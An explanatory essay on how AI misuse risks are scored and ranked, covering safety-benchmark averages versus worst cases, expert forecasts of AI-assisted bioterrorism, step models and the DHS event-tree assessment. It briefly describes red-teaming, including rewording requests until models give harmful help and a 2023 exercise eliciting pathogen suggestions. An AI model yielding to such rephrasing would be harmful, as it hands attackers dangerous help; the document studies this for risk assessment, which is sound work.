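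These studies suggest that panels are likely to agree roughly on which harms are worst, and that people who use a technology may value it differently from those who study its dangers. The studies are weaker evidence about AI misuse, because harms such as an AI-assisted pandemic have not happened, whereas doctors have treated thousands of heroin users. Experts on AI misuse may therefore disagree about the scores as well as the weights.

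A company that writes its own framework sets the scores, the weights or floors, and the list of options, and it also sells the product. It would be better for specialists to supply the scores and for a legislature or regulator to set the weights after hearing from victims and legitimate users. If these groups cannot agree, the regulator can still publish a ranking under each group's weights. A category near the top of every ranking deserves priority without further argument, and people can concentrate on the categories whose rank depends on the weights.

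### Averages and worst cases

Scores also depend on whether they describe a typical case or the worst one. The severity scores in the worked example refer to the worst plausible attack. If they referred to a typical attempt, biological weapons might get 30 for severity and cyberattack 40, because many attempts would fail. With equal weights, biological weapons would then have 45 points and cyberattack 52.5, and the top two risks would switch places.

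A scoring system tested on real data shows how large this effect can be. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public tests. They grouped the tests under the EU code's four specified risks. Because a model may have seen published questions in training, they reworded or reframed each request in several ways and placed it in a realistic work setting, with invented documents and a conversation history. A higher score means safer behavior.

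The average score includes every version of each request. The worst-case score averages only the lowest result for each request. If a model refuses a harmful request in four versions and helps in the fifth, its worst-case score for that request is zero.

| Model | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 |
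| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Across the 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points lower than the average. The lowest of several results cannot be higher than their average, and testing more versions tends to lower it further, so the differences between models are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B are level on average but more than 14 points apart in the worst case, so the average alone would hide how much easier it is to get harmful help from the Llama model by rephrasing. The best and worst models in the table are the same under both methods.

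For deliberate misuse, the worst case is usually a better guide than the average, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until something works. The average is closer to what an ordinary customer would encounter.

Users of the dashboard can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight on capability. This is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the factors instead of adding them as a weighted sum would. Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 81 and a capability of 51, and a weaker model has 64 and 19. With w at 0 the strong model leads by 81 to 64, but with w at 0.5 it trails by 63 to 72. The weaker model refuses less often, but it could do less to help an attacker.

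These scores compare AI models and do not rank the four risks, although the dashboard could easily give that impression. In one view, Anthropic's models score 85.7 for CBRN and 59.8 for harmful manipulation. The lower score means the models behaved less safely on the manipulation tests, but it does not measure which risk would do more damage. The manipulation scores are also the least reliable, because a human checker found that only 67% of the sampled rewrites in that category still tested the original harm, compared with 83% overall.

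Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then answer a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

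## Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models

Expected harm and weighted scores both require an estimate of how likely an attack is, but the most serious kinds of misuse have too short a record to estimate this from. Researchers therefore ask experts how likely the whole outcome is, or divide an attack into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

### A survey of 272 experts

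The *Delphi method* collects judgements from a panel without letting its most senior or talkative members dominate. Participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. Someone who misread a definition can correct the mistake, so any disagreement left after several rounds is probably about the substance.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to compare 24 AI risks, including misuse, accidents and social effects. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

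Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" covered 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that these bodies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

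The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new measures (95% confidence interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
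| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new measures are taken. Their estimates for every risk were lower with new measures, but none fell below 5%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10%, as did three of the risks in the table.

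These reductions are weak evidence of what controls would achieve. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so experts may have imagined quite different policies, and a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. They also didn't ask how much any measure would cost. The study therefore ranks dangers, but a government would still need to find out which ones it could reduce.

#### What the percentages mean

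The averages for the top five risks are nearly equal, and their intervals overlap. The intervals show roughly how much the average might change if the researchers had recruited other experts in the same way, but not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

The categories are also too broad to rank misuse risks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines biological weapons, autonomous weapons and malware, so nobody can use its score to rank biological weapons against malware. The category overlaps with "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

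This overlap makes the percentages hard to combine. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks all described the same few disasters, the chance could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

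The definition of a catastrophe causes a larger problem, because $100 billion is a much lower bar than a million deaths. A bioterrorism model described below treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $8.3 trillion, 83 times the financial threshold. Five years of US internet crime losses at the level the FBI recorded for 2025 would total about $104 billion. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could therefore count ordinary fraud as a catastrophe, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks can't be read as the chance of a million deaths.

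Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after pilot tests because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They accept that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

The choice of panel may have raised the estimates too. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Everyone rated their own specialty, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions) do.

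Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, which nobody can check for catastrophes that have not occurred. They call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. But they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and they call for urgent action on that basis. That argument works only if the percentages are roughly right as probabilities, and their own caution does not support reading them that way.

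### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A question about one specific event avoids the problem of overlapping categories. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI.

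| Assumption | Median specialist's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

If an event kills at least 100,000 people, an annual probability of 0.3% means an expected toll of at least 300 deaths a year, and 1.5% means at least 1,500. The generalists gave similar answers.

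The estimates in the second and third rows are in a surprising order. The specialists gave a slightly lower estimate for a world in which half of non-experts can make a live virus than for one in which an AI model does well on a test, although the first sounds more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that the specialists did not distinguish very finely between capabilities.

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and make the models harder to trick. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. In the forecast, these measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or nearly 90%, if countries and companies adopt them.

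#### How the forecasts turned out

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The condition that raised the median estimate to 1.5% was therefore met about five years earlier than most had expected.

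Specialists made the opposite mistake about practical help. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted three core tasks.

| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
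| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions. One trial with small groups of forecasters cannot establish that superforecasters are generally better, but it is a reason to include them on a panel. These forecasters also overestimated AI in the laboratory, while the earlier panel had underestimated it on a written test, so moving all the estimates in one direction would not correct both errors.

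Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 participants who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed, perhaps partly because participants had seen each other's forecasts, which can bring estimates closer together without making them more accurate. The figures include laboratory accidents, so the risk from misuse alone should be lower.

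The forecasters then considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose to only 0.7%. They thought a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

A model can make those other requirements explicit. A simple version for cybercrime is:

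expected yearly loss = number of gangs × attacks per gang × chance of success × loss per successful attack

Suppose that 1,000 gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected annual loss is $200 million. If AI makes two fairly modest changes, letting each gang attempt 30 attacks a year and raising the success rate to 6%, the expected loss rises by $160 million, or 80%, to $360 million.

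The 2025 study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes the same kind of comparison for phishing and ransomware.

Errors also multiply. If each of the four numbers in the example is twice the true value, the estimated loss is 16 times too high. In cybersecurity, analysts can at least compare their estimate of losses without AI against the losses that victims report, but analysts modeling mass-casualty terrorism have no such check.

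In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He estimates six numbers: how many people have a given level of training, what share could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. He makes separate estimates for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else.

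He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus and helps attackers draw up satisfactory plans. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets in the table show 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Chance of an epidemic each year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without this AI help | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
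| Righetti, with it | 1.0% (0.15 to 13) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, without it | 0.1% (0.01 to 1) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Reviewers, with it | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many graduates and other people would try to make a virus. For graduates, the share rises from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. The assumption is reasonable, since people rarely attempt what they think is impossible, but a test of AI capabilities provides no evidence for it. Readers who reject it can remove it and see how much the answer changes, which they can't do when an expert gives only a single figure for the whole risk.

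The model covers one kind of attack and assumes no new safeguards. It excludes state programmes and pathogens that do not cause epidemics, such as anthrax, so it does not estimate all biological risk from AI. However, it partly addresses the criticism in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which found much of the research in this field speculative. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test it. A step model provides such an account, and researchers can test some of the steps.

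### The US bioterrorism risk assessment

The US government had tried a far more elaborate version of this method two decades earlier. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats regularly so that officials could decide where to spend money on defence. The department's first assessment, completed in 2006, covered 28 biological agents.

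It used an *event tree*, a method that engineers had developed to study accidents at nuclear reactors. The tree begins with a terrorist group's decision to attack and branches at each later stage, such as the choice of target and agent, production, transport and detection. Experts gave every branch a probability. A complete path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. Analysts multiplied each scenario's probability by the deaths it would cause, added up the results for each agent, and ranked the 28 agents by their totals.

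The tree had 17 stages, and the largest tree for a single agent contained 192,928 scenarios. At the department's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee to review the method. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical errors, needless complexity and a mistaken treatment of how terrorists make decisions.

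#### Why fixed probabilities fail

Terrorists can look for the weakest defence, but the event tree gave their choices fixed probabilities, as if they were equipment failures. The National Research Council pointed out that the probability of a terrorist choosing an agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that the agent was much more or less effective than they had thought.

Suppose experts think an attacker has an 80% chance of choosing agent A, which would kill 10,000 people, and a 20% chance of choosing agent B, which would kill 8,000. The expected toll of an attack is 9,600. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts A's toll to 1,000. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls by 75%, to 2,400. But an attacker who hears about the vaccine and switches to B will kill 8,000, so the real reduction is only 17%. A model that ignores this displacement will overstate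 the benefit of almost any defence against a single agent.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) also argued that experts using this method before September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to planes as a weapon. Multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This is a good criticism of dismissing a threat because each detailed scenario is unlikely. It is less fair to event trees, which add up the scenarios, so thousands of improbable paths can still produce a large total. The total is wrong if the probabilities are wrong or important paths are missing.

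#### Errors and a misleading ranking

Some simpler mistakes were in the department's formulas for the expected number of attacks by a group. If a group that has carried out one attack has a probability λ of getting away with each further attack, the expected number is 1 ÷ (1 − λ), or 10 when λ = 0.9. The department's original formula gave 1.25, and the replacement it offered after the committee complained gave 91. The model multiplied deaths by this number, so either formula could make the result wrong by a factor of about eight or nine.

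The department also divided every agent's risk by the total for all 28, so that the scores added up to 1, and did not report the total. This preserved the ranking but did not show how large the danger was. If better detectors cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the published scores would not change. Officials therefore could not tell from the scores whether biological attack deserved more money than other threats, or whether earlier spending had helped.

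#### The proposed remedies

The committee wanted the model to work out what terrorists would do, instead of asking experts to predict it. Parnell and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- A decision tree treats choices by the attacker and the government as decisions, and leaves probabilities for things neither controls, such as how well an agent spreads.
- A three-stage model lets the government invest in defences, the attacker respond to the ones it can see, and the government then react with the resources it has.
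- A game-theoretic model works out each side's best choice given what the other might do, with random variation in the consequences.

The National Research Council also recommended simplifying the tree, replacing probability ranges with single estimates, and reporting the actual risk instead of each agent's share. Parnell and colleagues added calls for an independent review panel and more consultation with the people who would use the results.

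A weakness of these models is that they assume an attacker who understands the options and picks the most effective one. The National Research Council therefore expected their estimates to err on the high side. Real attackers are often less capable or have other goals. The Oregon commune that poisoned salad bars with salmonella wanted to keep voters at home, so a model of an attacker seeking the most deaths would not have predicted its choice. It is therefore sensible to run the model for several kinds of attacker and choose defences that work reasonably well against all of them.

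The DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in the department's 2008 version altered the committee's conclusions.

### From plausible to observed misuse

The numbers in a step model can come from a single demonstration, a controlled experiment or a police investigation, which deserve different amounts of trust. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, sort such evidence into three stages, which give the framework its name:

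- Plausibility: can the AI system enable this misuse at all?
- Performance: how well does it do so, compared with the alternatives?
- Observed use: do people actually misuse it in this way?

Researchers usually test plausibility by *red-teaming*, in which experts try to make a system do something harmful. One success shows that the misuse is possible, but a failure is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might produce the dangerous answer. Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding a safety margin by treating a system that comes close to a dangerous capability as plausibly having it.

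In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention. It was evidence that such misuse is plausible, but it did not test whether chatbots help more than a search engine does.

Performance tests include standard sets of questions, uplift trials and estimates of what a misuse would cost the attacker. In one field experiment, researchers sent letters written by people and by an AI model to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators replied to the AI's letters only slightly less often than to those written by people, which suggests that someone could use AI to fake public opinion. Researchers cannot ethically run some experiments of this kind, such as giving a new model to a real propaganda agency.

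Evidence of observed use comes from company monitoring, journalists' investigations and incident databases. It can show who misuses a system, for what and how often, and sometimes that experts were worried about the wrong threat. In the 1980s, US officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

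Fraud, sexual imagery and cyberattack have all reached the third stage. The public evidence on AI-assisted biological weapons is still mostly at the first two stages, with strong results on written tasks and weak results in the laboratory. This is a good reason to trust estimates for fraud more than those for biological weapons, but it does not show that fraud is more dangerous.

The stages also provide different inputs to a step model. Performance tests can improve the estimate of an attacker's chance of success, while observed use is the best guide to how many people try. For rare kinds of attack, the number of people who try remains mostly guesswork, even if the tests improve.

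### Should the estimates decide?

Other industries base some decisions directly on risk estimates. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, considers whether AI companies should adopt similar limits. It distinguishes a *risk threshold*, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a *capability threshold*, which limits what a model can do before it needs more safeguards.

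Risk thresholds make different dangers comparable. Without them, a company that sets separate capability limits for biology and cybersecurity may accept ten times as much expected harm from one as from the other without realising it. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. A fixed risk limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The three researchers suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different people estimate each step of an attack. They conclude that risk estimates should help to set capability thresholds and may inform decisions about particular models, but should not determine either. They would give the estimates more weight as the methods improve.

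Later work has made the estimates more explicit but not much more certain. Righetti shows how to turn a capability test into an expected number of deaths, but presents the result as one input to a decision. His central estimates are close to those in the epidemic surveys, at 0.1% to 0.3% a year without AI's help and roughly 1% with it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he also worked on the 2025 survey and used forecasting data in his model. His question also differed from the surveys', since he counted only attacks by lone individuals and very small groups.

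An estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 100 is a weak reason to move money away from helping known victims. But a government that ignores the estimate still has to set a budget, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the probability were close to zero.

An uncertain estimate can still settle a decision if its whole range lies above or below the government's limit on expected deaths. Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted misuse ranges from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. If the limit were 1,000, the whole range would exceed it, so the exact figure would matter little. With a limit of 10,000, the estimate could not show whether the risk was too high, and officials would have to rely on other considerations, such as how much a safeguard would burden legitimate research.

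Better data would help most where it could change the decision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend collecting evidence on near misses and small-scale harm. For biological weapons, the most useful evidence would be about how often capable people try to make them. Police and intelligence agencies are more likely to have that evidence than AI companies.
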